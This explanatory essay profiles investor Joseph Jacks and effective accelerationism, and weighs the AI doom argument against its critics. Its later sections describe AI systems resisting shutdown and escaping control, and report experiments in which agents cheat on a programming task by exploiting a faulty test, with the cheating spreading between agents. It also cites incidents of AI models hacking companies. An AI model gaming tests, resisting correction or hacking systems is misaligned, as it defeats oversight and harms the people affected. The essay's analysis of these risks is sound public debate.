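# Joseph Jacks on Effective Accelerationism and AI Doom Arguments

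## Joseph Jacks, e/acc and the AI doom argument

Joseph Jacks, or JJ, is a San Francisco venture capitalist and the founder of OSS Capital, which funds companies built on open-source software. He supports effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and wants faster development of technology, especially AI, with few restrictions. He rejects the AI doom argument, which holds that AI far more capable than people would probably escape human control and cause human extinction. Jacks is not an AI researcher. His view is of interest mainly because his business depends on companies that publish their technology, and part of the dispute over AI risk is about whether anyone should be free to publish powerful AI systems.

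### An investor in open source

Jacks held sales, engineering, product and strategy jobs at several software companies, including Talend and TIBCO, according to a biography from the podcast SustainOSS. He then founded Kismatic, one of the first companies to build a business around Kubernetes, a system from Google for running software across many machines. Apprenda, a larger software company, bought Kismatic in 2016. Jacks also started KubeCon, the Kubernetes community's conference, which Kismatic donated to a non-profit foundation the same year. His next start-up failed, but he had begun to blog about open-source companies, and in 2018 the blog led him to start OSS Capital, an investment firm. He told TechCrunch in *Joseph Jacks bets on open source startups* that he had no investing experience at the time. By about late 2024 the firm had raised three funds of around $50 million each and made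 about 80 investments.

OSS Capital invests in commercial open-source software (COSS). According to Buteau, in *Lessons from Joseph Jacks*, Jacks uses the term only for a business whose product depends on an open-source technology that the business itself develops. Most such companies give away a working core and charge for hosting or for features that large customers need. Jacks distinguishes the business from the licence. He told TechCrunch that open source is a way of licensing and developing technology, and "that is not what I invest in." He expects companies with an open core to replace closed ones, and he thinks capitalism promotes good behaviour better than philanthropy does. These convictions are older than e/acc. In October 2018, SiliconANGLE's *Open-source software will eat everything in its path* reported his belief that open source would take over the software industry.

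AI complicates the idea of open source. Ordinary software has source code, which programmers write and others can read and change. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numerical parameters learned in training rather than written line by line. A developer who releases open weights lets other people run the model and adapt it with further training. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes a fuller standard of openness, objects that such a release can leave out the training code and data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model or check what went into it.

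In June 2023 Heather Meeker, a licensing lawyer and Jacks's partner at OSS Capital, announced a project to define open weights after a post by Jacks on the subject had drawn interest. In *Toward an Open Weights Definition*, Meeker (2023) wanted a simple definition quickly. It would keep the old principle that anyone may use the material for any purpose, and it would leave privacy, human rights and rights in training data to others. Through the project, OSS Capital also wanted to avoid a ban on AI "because governments perceive AI as a threat to their power."

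In May 2026 the G7's digital and technology ministers wrote that the meanings of "open-weight" and "open source" AI remained contested. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs. Open Weights* summarises the four grades of openness they proposed. The most open grade makes everything public, including the training data. The next, open source AI, includes the full training code but may not include the data. The third, open weights AI, includes only the weights and the code needed to run them, under an open-source licence. The lowest grade covers models whose weights anyone can inspect but whose licence restricts their use.

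### What e/acc claims

An X user using the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and whose members had long promoted research on AI risk. Jezos admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, but according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, it caught the attention of the investor Marc Andreessen and of Garry Tan, president of the start-up programme Y Combinator. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, Forbes identified Jezos in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since co-founded Extropic, which designs chips for AI.

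Verdon and an anonymous co-founder, bayeslord, set out their theory in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). *Notes* starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about the origin of life. When a steady supply of free energy (energy that can do work), such as sunlight, drives a collection of matter, the matter may settle into forms that are good at absorbing that energy and releasing it as heat. On this account, living things are one such form. They replicate because more copies burn more energy, and intelligence helps them find more of it. *Notes* then extends this reasoning to groups, arguing that companies and states compete for resources, that the market moves resources to whichever of them are useful, and that capitalism is therefore "a form of intelligence."

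The physics underneath is a relation that Gavin Crooks derived in the late 1990s. For a system whose surroundings have temperature *T*, it reads, in simplified form:

P(path) / P(path in reverse) = exp(*Q* / *kT*)

Here *Q* is the heat that the system gives off along the path and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The more heat a process releases, the exponentially less likely it is to run backwards. In a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon goes further. He says that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely", so the universe has a bias toward certain futures.

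Crooks's relation is not enough to support his claim, because it compares a process with its own reversal. Comparing two different futures also requires accounting for the energy of each end state and how easily the system can get there, and the future that burns more energy may be the less likely one. England's hypothesis is a serious proposal about matter, but its extension to companies and markets is an analogy, and the founders' notes contain no calculation to support it.

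The founders use biology to argue against regulation. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* states Fisher's theorem as the claim that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. The founders infer that a society adapts fastest when many firms and ideas compete, and that regulators, who work from crude models of a chaotic system, do harm by suppressing variety. The argument has some merit as a warning against central planning. But fitness in Fisher's sense is success at reproducing, so a population of companies or AI systems could become fitter without becoming better for people.

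The founders also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life." They expect that minds will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people will most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside AI that is entirely non-biological. He does not aim to replace humanity, but his theory values the growth of intelligence in general, so human survival needs a separate defence.

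### From "is" to "ought"

Most of this is description, whether true or false. The founders begin to recommend something when they write that one goal of e/acc is to acknowledge the adaptive principle and to "help its acceleration." A few lines later, they write of following the "will of the universe."

David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals pass from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. On the usual reading, he meant that facts can't settle what anyone should do without at least one premise about value. A reader commenting below the founders' notes makes this objection with a story. A doctor declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things, and spends the visit explaining the nitrogen cycle. Even if everything the doctor says about nitrogen is right, it doesn't give her a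 reason to die.

A defender of e/acc can answer that cancer works against the growth of life, so the theory gives no reason to welcome it. That is fair, but it assumes that the growth of life is worth having, which thermodynamics does not establish.

Verdon does supply a premise about value, though he does not present it as a reply to Hume. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the core thesis of e/acc is that adaptation got humanity here and "that process is good and we should keep it going." One of his arguments is that people have a responsibility to extend the process because it produced them. This is weak, since the same process produced smallpox, which people have no responsibility to preserve. Another is that systems that are good at growing will be more common in the future, so people should align themselves with that future and accelerate. But the likelihood that something will prevail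 is not in itself a reason to help it. Verdon also wanted a movement because he thinks belief in a better future makes it more probable and pessimism makes it less so, which means the outcome is not fixed and people still need a reason to choose growth.

His best reason is prudential: conscious life is precious, and the options are "to grow or die." Hume's objection has little force here, because anyone who wants conscious life to survive already holds the value the argument needs. That leaves the factual question of whether faster AI development makes survival more likely, and the doom argument is that it does not.

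Verdon took up the matter again in a recorded debate with Connor Leahy, a prominent advocate of restrictions on AI. The chapter list of *Showdown between e/acc leader and doomer* shows about ten minutes on "Is vs ought", after a longer passage on growth and value. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI could well cause extinction, took notes on the whole debate in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*. According to these notes, Verdon briefly but clearly admitted that free energy and growth are not his only final values. The admission makes his position more humane, but it also means that he can no longer justify growth by physics alone and has to weigh it against the other things he values.

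### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known form of the AI doom argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published the current version of the argument in September 2025 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is roughly as follows.

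1. Capability does not bring good values. Skill at predicting the world and planning in it can serve almost any goal, kind or cruel or pointless. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis. It says nothing about which goals an AI will have, only that great intelligence does not rule out bad ones. The founders of e/acc are more hopeful. They expect conscious forms of intelligence to outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones, but even if that were so, a conscious mind might still care nothing for people.

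2. Most goals reward gaining power and resisting shutdown. Money, energy and computing power help with nearly any project, and so does continuing to exist. Leahy illustrated the problem on Clearer Thinking, a podcast, when the host asked why people could not just turn a dangerous AI off. He imagined a robot with orders to fetch coffee as fast as possible, which smashes through a wall and runs over the cats on its way to the machine. Such a robot also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because a robot that is off fetches no coffee. It needs no fear of death and no wish for power. The step does assume an AI that pursues its goals persistently and can foresee what would stop it.

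3. Training does not reliably instil the intended goals. Yudkowsky and Soares put great weight on the fact that engineers grow modern AI and do not design it part by part. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. The engineers choose the score, but they do not write the motives that come to produce good scores, and they cannot yet read those motives off the numbers with any confidence. The book's comparison is with evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes. It produced creatures that enjoy sweetness and sex, and once those creatures were clever enough they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. An AI could likewise behave well throughout its training and want something else when it has new options.

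4. A first failure with superhuman AI may be final. Engineers usually learn from accidents. While an AI is too weak to overpower its makers, they can find its faults and retrain it. Once it is strong enough, a fault that they missed can cost them the ability to correct anything. The safety methods must therefore work the first time under conditions that nobody could fully test beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with space probes, which engineers cannot bring back for repair after launch. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes Yudkowsky's standard as "all-or-nothing", and contrasts it with the view of other speakers at the same event that several layers of imperfect safeguards could be enough.

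If all this is right, the machine would kill people without malice, by putting the energy and matter they depend on to other uses. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and call for an international halt. At the event Mindplex covered, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply.

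The doom argument's claim that intelligence can serve bad goals is modest and well supported by human history. The argument depends much more on its claim about training, which experiments on existing models can help test. The claim that a first failure would be final is the hardest to check, since a full test would mean risking that failure.

The New Atlantis notes that both founders, Verdon and bayeslord, have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord calls "reliability engineering." Verdon thinks markets will do most of this work. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does, and that customers will not pay for unreliable products. People bred wolves into dogs by selecting for usefulness, and he expects selection to shape AI the same way. But buyers, like engineers, select for behaviour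 they can see, which leaves open Yudkowsky's question about what an AI will do once it no longer needs their approval.

Verdon also won't estimate the probability of doom, because he considers the world too chaotic to forecast. This is hard to square with his view that growth can be forecast from physics. He is surer of the danger that a few companies and a government will together control AI and use it to oppress everyone else. He wants open-source AI to stay close behind the leading companies so that no one gets far ahead. This argument for openness depends little on thermodynamics, and it is the part of e/acc closest to Jacks's business.

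## What Jacks has said and done in support of e/acc

Jacks has put money into this part of e/acc, but there is little documentation of his place in the movement. One interview covered e/acc by name, and the rest of the evidence concerns open models and Bittensor, a network that pays people in cryptocurrency for AI work. Many people want open AI and distrust large companies without sharing Verdon's wish to accelerate, so this evidence shows sympathy with some of e/acc's aims more than membership of the movement.

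### The Complete Tech Heads interview

Tom Edwards, host of the podcast Complete Tech Heads, conducted the interview, which came out before mid-May 2024. He titled it *AI over-regulation will hold us back by CENTURIES*, putting the words in quotation marks with Jacks's name after them, so the title is a fairly direct statement of Jacks's position on regulation.

For the first fourteen minutes the two men talked about open-source business. They then spent seven minutes on OpenAI and regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. They spent just under six minutes on a chapter headed "e/acc vs Doomerism" and three more on whether humanity could lose control of AI. The last chapters covered the difference between open-source and open-weights AI, and flaws in the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models.

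Edwards's page has no transcript, so the chapter list shows what they discussed but not how Jacks described his own relation to e/acc. Accelerationists use the word "doomerism" for their opponents' view, but a host usually writes the chapter titles, so the word may not be Jacks's. Edwards probably didn't fully share Jacks's views, since he did not reliably side with the industry. Soon afterwards he made an episode about the resignation of OpenAI's head of alignment, in which he asked how worried people should be.

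Much of the argument over e/acc took place on X, in posts and in Spaces, which are live audio discussions that may not be recorded. Jacks posts there as @JosephJacks_, and his 2023 post on open weights led to the project that Meeker announced. But no post in which he declares himself a member of e/acc or answers Yudkowsky is readily available, nor is a recording of a Space he shared with Verdon. The evidence supports describing him as someone who takes the accelerationist side on regulation, but not as one of the movement's organisers or theorists.

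### Llama and the limits of "open source"

On 31 July 2024 the software podcast Changelog published *Open is the way*, a nearly two-hour interview with Jacks. It covered his investments, companies that abandon their open-source licences, and Meta's release of the language model Llama 3.1 a week earlier. The hosts put "open source" in quotation marks when they described that release.

According to Buteau, Jacks argued that a model's weights are a different kind of thing from source code, so the traditional vocabulary of open source does not fit releases such as Llama very well. This argument went against his own side's marketing, since Meta and many accelerationists were happy to call Llama open source, and it is some evidence that he was sincere about definitions.

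According to Buteau, Jacks stressed in another interview that an open-source licence should not discriminate against any user or use. Llama 3.1 did not meet that standard, because Meta's licence listed forbidden uses and required the very largest technology companies to ask for permission. The principle is well established for ordinary software and has worked well there. For a powerful AI model, it means that the developer cannot use the licence to keep the model from people who intend harm. A licence would not stop a determined criminal anyway, so the decision whether to release the weights at all matters more.

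The problem of abandoned licences, discussed in the interview, also arises in AI. A software company may attract users and outside contributors with open code and then put later versions under a stricter licence. OSS Capital tries to prevent this by asking for the right to consent to any change in the licence of a company's core product. Similarly, an AI developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it can keep its next model private, leaving the public dependent on an ageing one. Anyone who relies on open models to limit the power of large companies therefore relies partly on those companies' continued generosity, unless someone else can afford to train competitive models.

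By then, Jacks was treating AI, cryptocurrency and ordinary software as connected. His talk at a conference for WordPress users, *Open Source Is Eating Software Faster Than Software Is Eating the World* (Jacks, 2024), presented open source as the most important trend in technology and discussed its consequences for all three. The title adapts Andreessen's line that software is eating the world.

### The commitment to Bittensor

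In January 2024, Jacks took his largest known step towards e/acc's programme by announcing that OSS Capital would commit $25 million to Bittensor. The money was for grants, start-ups, direct participation in the network and long-term holdings of its cryptocurrency, TAO. Buteau's summary gives a horizon of more than ten years. The sum is about half the size of one of OSS Capital's funds, a large amount for a firm that had until then specialised in young software companies.

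Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana founded Bittensor in 2021. Fortune (2025) compares it to Bitcoin, in which computer owners, known as miners, earn coins for processing and securing transactions. Bittensor's miners earn TAO by doing AI work. The comparison leaves out that AI work is harder to check. Any computer can check a Bitcoin miner's work almost instantly because the answer to a puzzle is either right or wrong, but a language model's answer can be better or worse in many ways, so somebody has to judge it.

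Bittensor handles this by dividing the work into markets called subnets. A subnet's owner chooses the task, such as running language models for paying customers, and how to measure success. Miners compete to do the task, and other participants, called validators, test and score them. The network then issues new TAO and distributes it according to the scores. A validator's scores count for more if it has more tokens staked, meaning locked up in the network as a deposit. Like Bitcoin, TAO has a maximum supply of 21 million, and the rate at which the network issues new tokens halves at intervals.

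In February 2025, each Bittensor subnet got its own "alpha" token, priced in TAO (Khatri, 2025, *Why Bittensor (TAO) is drawing in crypto investors*). Investors could then bet on a single subnet and not just on the whole network, and the market's opinion of a subnet began to matter much more. This is close to the e/acc founders' view of capitalism as a form of intelligence.

### Why decentralised AI appeals to e/acc

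A few weeks after Jacks's announcement, Verdon explained in an X Space why e/acc wants computing power spread widely. In the transcript, AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), he warns of "AI enabled tyranny", in which governments and large companies use AI to steer what people think. He argues that people could resist only with the help of a personal AI that those institutions do not control, which requires models that anyone may share and hardware that anyone may own. He therefore opposes mandatory registration of AI chips and hidden mechanisms that would let a government disable them.

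Verdon also said he had lost his first account on the platform after posting that COVID came from a laboratory, and he took this as a warning of what central control of AI could bring. Losing a social media account is far less serious than tyranny, but he is right that whoever controls a widely used AI system could influence opinion on a larger scale than any newspaper could.

Open weights solve only part of Verdon's problem, because a large model needs more computing power than most people have at home. Someone who downloads one may still have to rent machines from Amazon or Google, which could refuse to serve them. Bittensor offers a way to buy computing power from strangers with spare machines. Steeves told Fortune in 2024 that the aim was a supercomputer "bigger than any government or corporation" could build centrally. Jacks's investment therefore closely fits the purpose of Verdon's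 programme. Verdon may not have led him to it, however, since many supporters of cryptocurrency distrusted central control long before e/acc.

It is less certain whether Bittensor spreads power, because anyone can join as a miner but the tokens are unevenly held. Fortune puts the 2024 holdings of three early backers at around $200 million for Polychain, $100 million for Digital Currency Group and $50 million for Dao5. All three run validators, according to Khatri, so they help decide which miners get paid. Jacks estimated in 2025 that Digital Currency Group, the largest holder, had about 500,000 TAO, or 2.4% of the maximum supply. That gives it far more influence than a hobbyist with a graphics card has, though not a monopoly.

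The network also still has a leader. In 2026 Steeves gave up the title of chief executive at the Opentensor Foundation, which supports Bittensor. Four months later, according to the cryptocurrency news site BSCN, he acknowledged in an essay that the network's core direction still ran through him, and defended this as necessary to keep pace with AI. This is awkward for a project whose appeal rests on having nobody in charge. If speed requires central direction, e/acc's goals of faster progress and dispersed power conflict, and the founders do not say in their notes on e/acc which should take priority. Bittensor is still more open than a company that owns all its machines, because its miners can leave and its code is public.

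Jacks and Sami Kassab, then also a partner at OSS Capital, were the guests on *Could Bittensor End Up Being the Only Crypto/AI Project That Matters?*, an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Unchained recorded before May 2025. After more than an hour on tokens and subnets, they discussed the threat that AI poses to humanity and whether Bittensor could reduce it. A dispersed network is a plausible defence against a company or state that hoards AI. It is much less obviously a defence against an AI that escapes human control, because a system running on thousands of privately owned machines is harder to switch off.

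### His financial interest

Unchained described Jacks and Kassab as having "gone all-in on Bittensor", and the list of Jacks's interests by August 2025 bears this out.

- OSS Capital owned TAO. It had also invested in Nous Research, a company that develops open AI models.
- The firm had led a $10.5 million investment in Manifold Labs, which builds on Bittensor. The Tao Daily's *TAO Synergies Appoints JJ as Advisor to Digital Asset Treasury Strategy* calls this the largest venture investment in a Bittensor subnet up to that time.
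- Jacks was co-founder and chief executive of Latent Holdings, which ran two subnets, as *TAO Synergies appoints Joseph Jacks as advisor for treasury strategy* (2025) reports. One of them, TAO Hash, pays for Bitcoin mining and aims to make it less concentrated. Latent Holdings also made TAO.app, a site for tracking the network's statistics.
- On 26 August 2025 TAO Synergies (2025) announced that it had engaged Jacks as an adviser. The company, listed on the Nasdaq exchange, buys and holds TAO. It had 42,111 of the tokens earlier that month, according to TAO Synergies, or about $15 million worth at the price implied by Jacks's estimate of Digital Currency Group's holdings in May.

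Jacks therefore gains when people want TAO, and they have more reason to want it if they believe companies like OpenAI should not control AI. Khatri notes that this belief underlies investors' interest in decentralised AI generally. Jacks could also lose a good deal from the policies that people worried about extinction tend to favour. A licence requirement for powerful models, or a register of AI chips, would be hard to apply to a network that anyone can join anonymously, and a government that took such rules seriously might ban the network instead.

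Jacks's stake in Bittensor is a good reason to want independent support for his claims about the benefits of decentralised AI and the drawbacks of regulation. It doesn't make his views wrong or insincere. He held the underlying views for years before he had any stake, and people often invest in what they believe in.

Some of Jacks's public appearances also had a host with a financial interest in the subject. James Altucher, a writer and podcaster, recorded at least two conversations about Bittensor with Jacks around the middle of 2025. Altucher led the investment strategy at TAO Synergies when the company took Jacks on, and he says in *The Next OpenAI is Tokenized* that he buys TAO every month. He also complains there that a few giant companies hoard and ration AI, but this is not evidence of what Jacks thinks.

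### Jacks in 2025 and 2026

Khatri's article of May 2025 contains the fullest record of Jacks's own words from this period. "Bittensor is to capitalism what Bitcoin is to fiat," he told her. Governments issue fiat money without backing it with gold or anything else, and Bitcoin replaces the government with fixed rules about who receives new coins. Jacks seems to have meant that Bittensor does something similar for investment, by paying for useful work according to a formula instead of relying on firms and financiers to choose what to fund. This goes further than claiming that Bittensor is a cheap place to run AI models, and it is the closest he comes to e/acc's theory of markets.

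Jacks said that other companies combining AI and cryptocurrency had raised several hundred million dollars and produced far less than Bittensor, which had raised nothing from venture capital. The claim about venture capital is true only in a narrow sense. Bittensor may not have sold shares to venture firms, but the venture firms Polychain and Dao5 together held about $250 million of its tokens in 2024. Jacks thought that many of these rivals should become Bittensor subnets, although one of the companies Khatri named was Nous Research, in which Jacks had invested.

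His main example was Chutes, a subnet that runs AI models for customers and had processed nearly 2 trillion pieces of text within a few months. Jacks said it would probably be worth $10 billion to $15 billion if it were a start-up like Anthropic or Mistral. But Anthropic and Mistral develop their own models, which is the expensive part, and the volume of text is weak evidence of profit when newly issued TAO helps to pay the miners. Tekin Salimi of Dao5 told Khatri that some subnets would have to become profitable enough to survive without that subsidy, and that the biggest risk to the network was that they would fail to find a market. Salimi's firm would lose money if Bittensor failed, so his warning deserves more weight than a rival's would.

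Jacks does not retreat from his earlier position in these statements, but they are about Bittensor, not e/acc or human extinction. Verdon has continued to discuss AI acceleration, the subject he and Jacks share. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, published by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in April 2026, he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress and whether open source and decentralisation can keep its benefits from going to a few.

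## His objections to AI doom arguments, and the replies

The Complete Tech Heads interview covers four subjects that bear on the AI doom argument: loss of control, the flaws of the transformer, regulatory capture and the harms of over-regulation. Without a transcript from Edwards, Jacks's reasoning on them is hard to reconstruct. Other sceptics have argued all four points in writing, so the objections can be tested without guessing at Jacks's version of them.

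### Loss of control

The chapter on control is titled "Could humanity lose control and agency over AI?", and Jacks's answer is unknown. People who answer no usually reject Yudkowsky's claim that training does not reliably give an AI the goals its engineers intend. If training can do this reliably, it matters much less that an AI with bad goals would have reason to resist shutdown.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a fuller sceptical case, separate from Jacks's, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticises the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The three founded Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces for training AI to do people's jobs, so they too have a financial stake in the answer. They object that the book's comparison with evolution fails because evolution could only select whole genomes, while training adjusts a network's parameters directly. They add that when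 models have misbehaved, for instance by scheming or posting antisemitic remarks, the faults have looked human rather than alien. They also point out that engineers have made each generation of models safer by finding and fixing faults. They still want safety research, and they expect it to succeed.

The first objection does weaken the comparison with evolution. But fine control over numbers gives engineers control over motives only if they know which numbers produce which motives, and mostly they don't. An AI with human-like faults could also be dangerous, as a person with ordinary selfishness and superhuman abilities would be. The record of steady repair is better evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they never doubted engineers could repair weak systems, and that they worry about the first system strong enough to prevent repair. This answer is consistent, but if the good behaviour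 of weak AI does not count against the doom argument, almost nothing that anyone could observe in advance would. The argument's conclusion may still be true, but it is hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain of it.

Experiments can at least show how well training works on present systems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and was told not to cheat. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier work, with each piece marked accepted or rejected. Of those that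 saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had already been accepted into the record.

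These agents were probably not pursuing secret aims. When a single sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated with no example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission. Results also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the figures do not show how often cheating would start and spread by itself in ordinary work.

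One of the experiments challenges the hope that many dispersed AI systems will keep one another in check. Vaid connected 256 agents in a network, let each see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater. Within three rounds of the first cheat, 30% of the agents were cheating. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the overall rate stayed at 12%. Many agents therefore don't necessarily provide many independent safeguards, particularly if they run copies of the same model.

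Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended dispersal in an essay in August 2026. He thinks the biggest risk from AI is that one entity will have too much control, and he announced that Meta would again release open weights (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Meta's board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, replied by citing recent incidents. AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times (Fortune, 2026). Aguirre asked how Meta expected to control something far more capable. The incidents are a fair answer to the claim that loss of control is pure speculation, but people did not lose the ability to correct AI in general, which is what Yudkowsky fears.

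Open weights make the problem harder, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

The evidence on training is also encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents act as alignment researchers and propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The best methods reduced the failures significantly and largely preserved the models' general ability. These methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against,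 in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers did not improve their results.

If AI can do this work, safety research might keep pace with AI itself, much as Barnett and colleagues expect. But the agents had benchmarks to measure their success, and no benchmark exists for the kind of fault Yudkowsky describes, which no test reveals until the AI is too strong to correct. A model 4.7 times larger is also still small. Vaid's results do not establish Yudkowsky's case either, because an agent that cheats on a programming test has not shown a lasting goal of its own or any ability to resist its makers. Together, the two papers suggest that training can go wrong in ways its designers did not intend, and that engineers can correct many such faults once they can measure them. It remains unclear whether they will find the important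 ones in time.

### The flaws of the transformer

A transformer produces text one piece at a time, weighing the earlier pieces at each step. Critics in 2024 often argued that this design could imitate reasoning but not sustain it, because small errors would build up over a long answer and nothing in the design made the system plan ahead. Jacks discussed the transformer's flaws with Edwards, but it is unclear whether he had this criticism in mind.

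The criticism denies an assumption behind Yudkowsky's argument, that present methods will lead to AI far more capable than people, but it doesn't refute any of the argument's four steps. If present methods won't lead to such AI, the danger is at least further off, and there is more time to prepare.

Mathematics is a good test because one false step can ruin a long proof. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours and a computer checked the proof. The mathematician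 Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents completed a very long and difficult argument without the errors that were expected to stop them.

The strong form of the 2024 objection is therefore wrong, at least as a claim about what AI systems can do. A weaker form still holds, because skill at proofs does not guarantee skill at running a business or winning a war. An AI can try many approaches to a proof and discard the failures, since a mathematician or a program can check each one. Business and war offer no such check. OpenAI also does not publish the full designs of its models, so the success may come partly from improvements on the basic transformer. That would support some criticism of the transformer, but it would not give people any more time.

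A replacement for the transformer would not necessarily be safer either. The book argues that engineers grow AI, and Jim Rutt, interviewing Soares on a podcast, applied that point to deep learning in general. It holds for any large network whose behaviour comes from training. If engineers still could not read the networks built on a better architecture, the worry about goals would remain, and the danger might come sooner because AI would be more capable. The objection would be stronger if the replacement were a system whose goals its makers could write down and inspect.

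### OpenAI and regulatory capture

Many people had already accused OpenAI of regulatory capture by the time Jacks and Edwards discussed it. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable AI models. A large company can afford the lawyers and testing that a licence requires, but a small competitor may not be able to, and someone who gives a model away has no revenue from it to pay for them.

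Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* describes the charge as Andreessen and others made it in July 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers above a certain computing threshold to notify the government and test their models for safety. Critics thought this was a step toward rules that would in effect outlaw open-source AI and leave a tiny cartel in control of the technology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so we don't know whether such rules would have followed.

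*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, makes a deeper argument that does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Howard writes that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subservience, and that safety rules that centralise AI could create such a difference. He argues that open development lets more people find and counter threats, as it has in computer security. He would regulate high-risk uses of AI, not the development of models.

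This objection concerns who would benefit from the remedy, and it doesn't dispute any step of Yudkowsky's argument. A company can profit from a rule that is also necessary. For example, a drug company gains when regulators keep a rival's untested medicine off the market, but the medicine may still be dangerous. OpenAI's motives would explain why it wanted a licence, but they don't affect whether people could control a superhuman AI. The charge also fits Yudkowsky's own remedy poorly, because an international halt would stop OpenAI along with everyone else.

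If motives did count, they would count against both sides. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter from July 2026, says open models strengthen competition and spread the benefits of AI. Its signatories include Andreessen Horowitz, Dell and IBM. Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, and many of the other signatories would also gain from cheap models they could build on. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes the letter as an attempt to head off possible government restrictions, and notes that Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, did not sign. Every party was defending its own business, but the letter may still be right about competition.

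Whether a rule amounts to regulatory capture is better judged by whom it covers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with revenue above the same amount to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires a licence to release a model. OpenAI and Meta meet these thresholds, but a start-up of the kind OSS Capital funds is very unlikely to, so most of the burden falls on the large companies that capture is supposed to benefit.

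Thresholds can change, however. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and opponents complained that start-ups would soon be spending that much. Broadband Breakfast (2026) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because of objections from the technology industry. A revenue threshold largely avoids this problem, since a start-up with high costs and few customers stays below it. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a more ambitious bill from 2026 that would require licences only of developers with very large revenue and spending on AI. An early analysis concluded that the bill would not kill open source but that the regulator could move the thresholds. This is a sensible worry about regulatory capture, but it is a better reason to write the thresholds into the law than to have no law.

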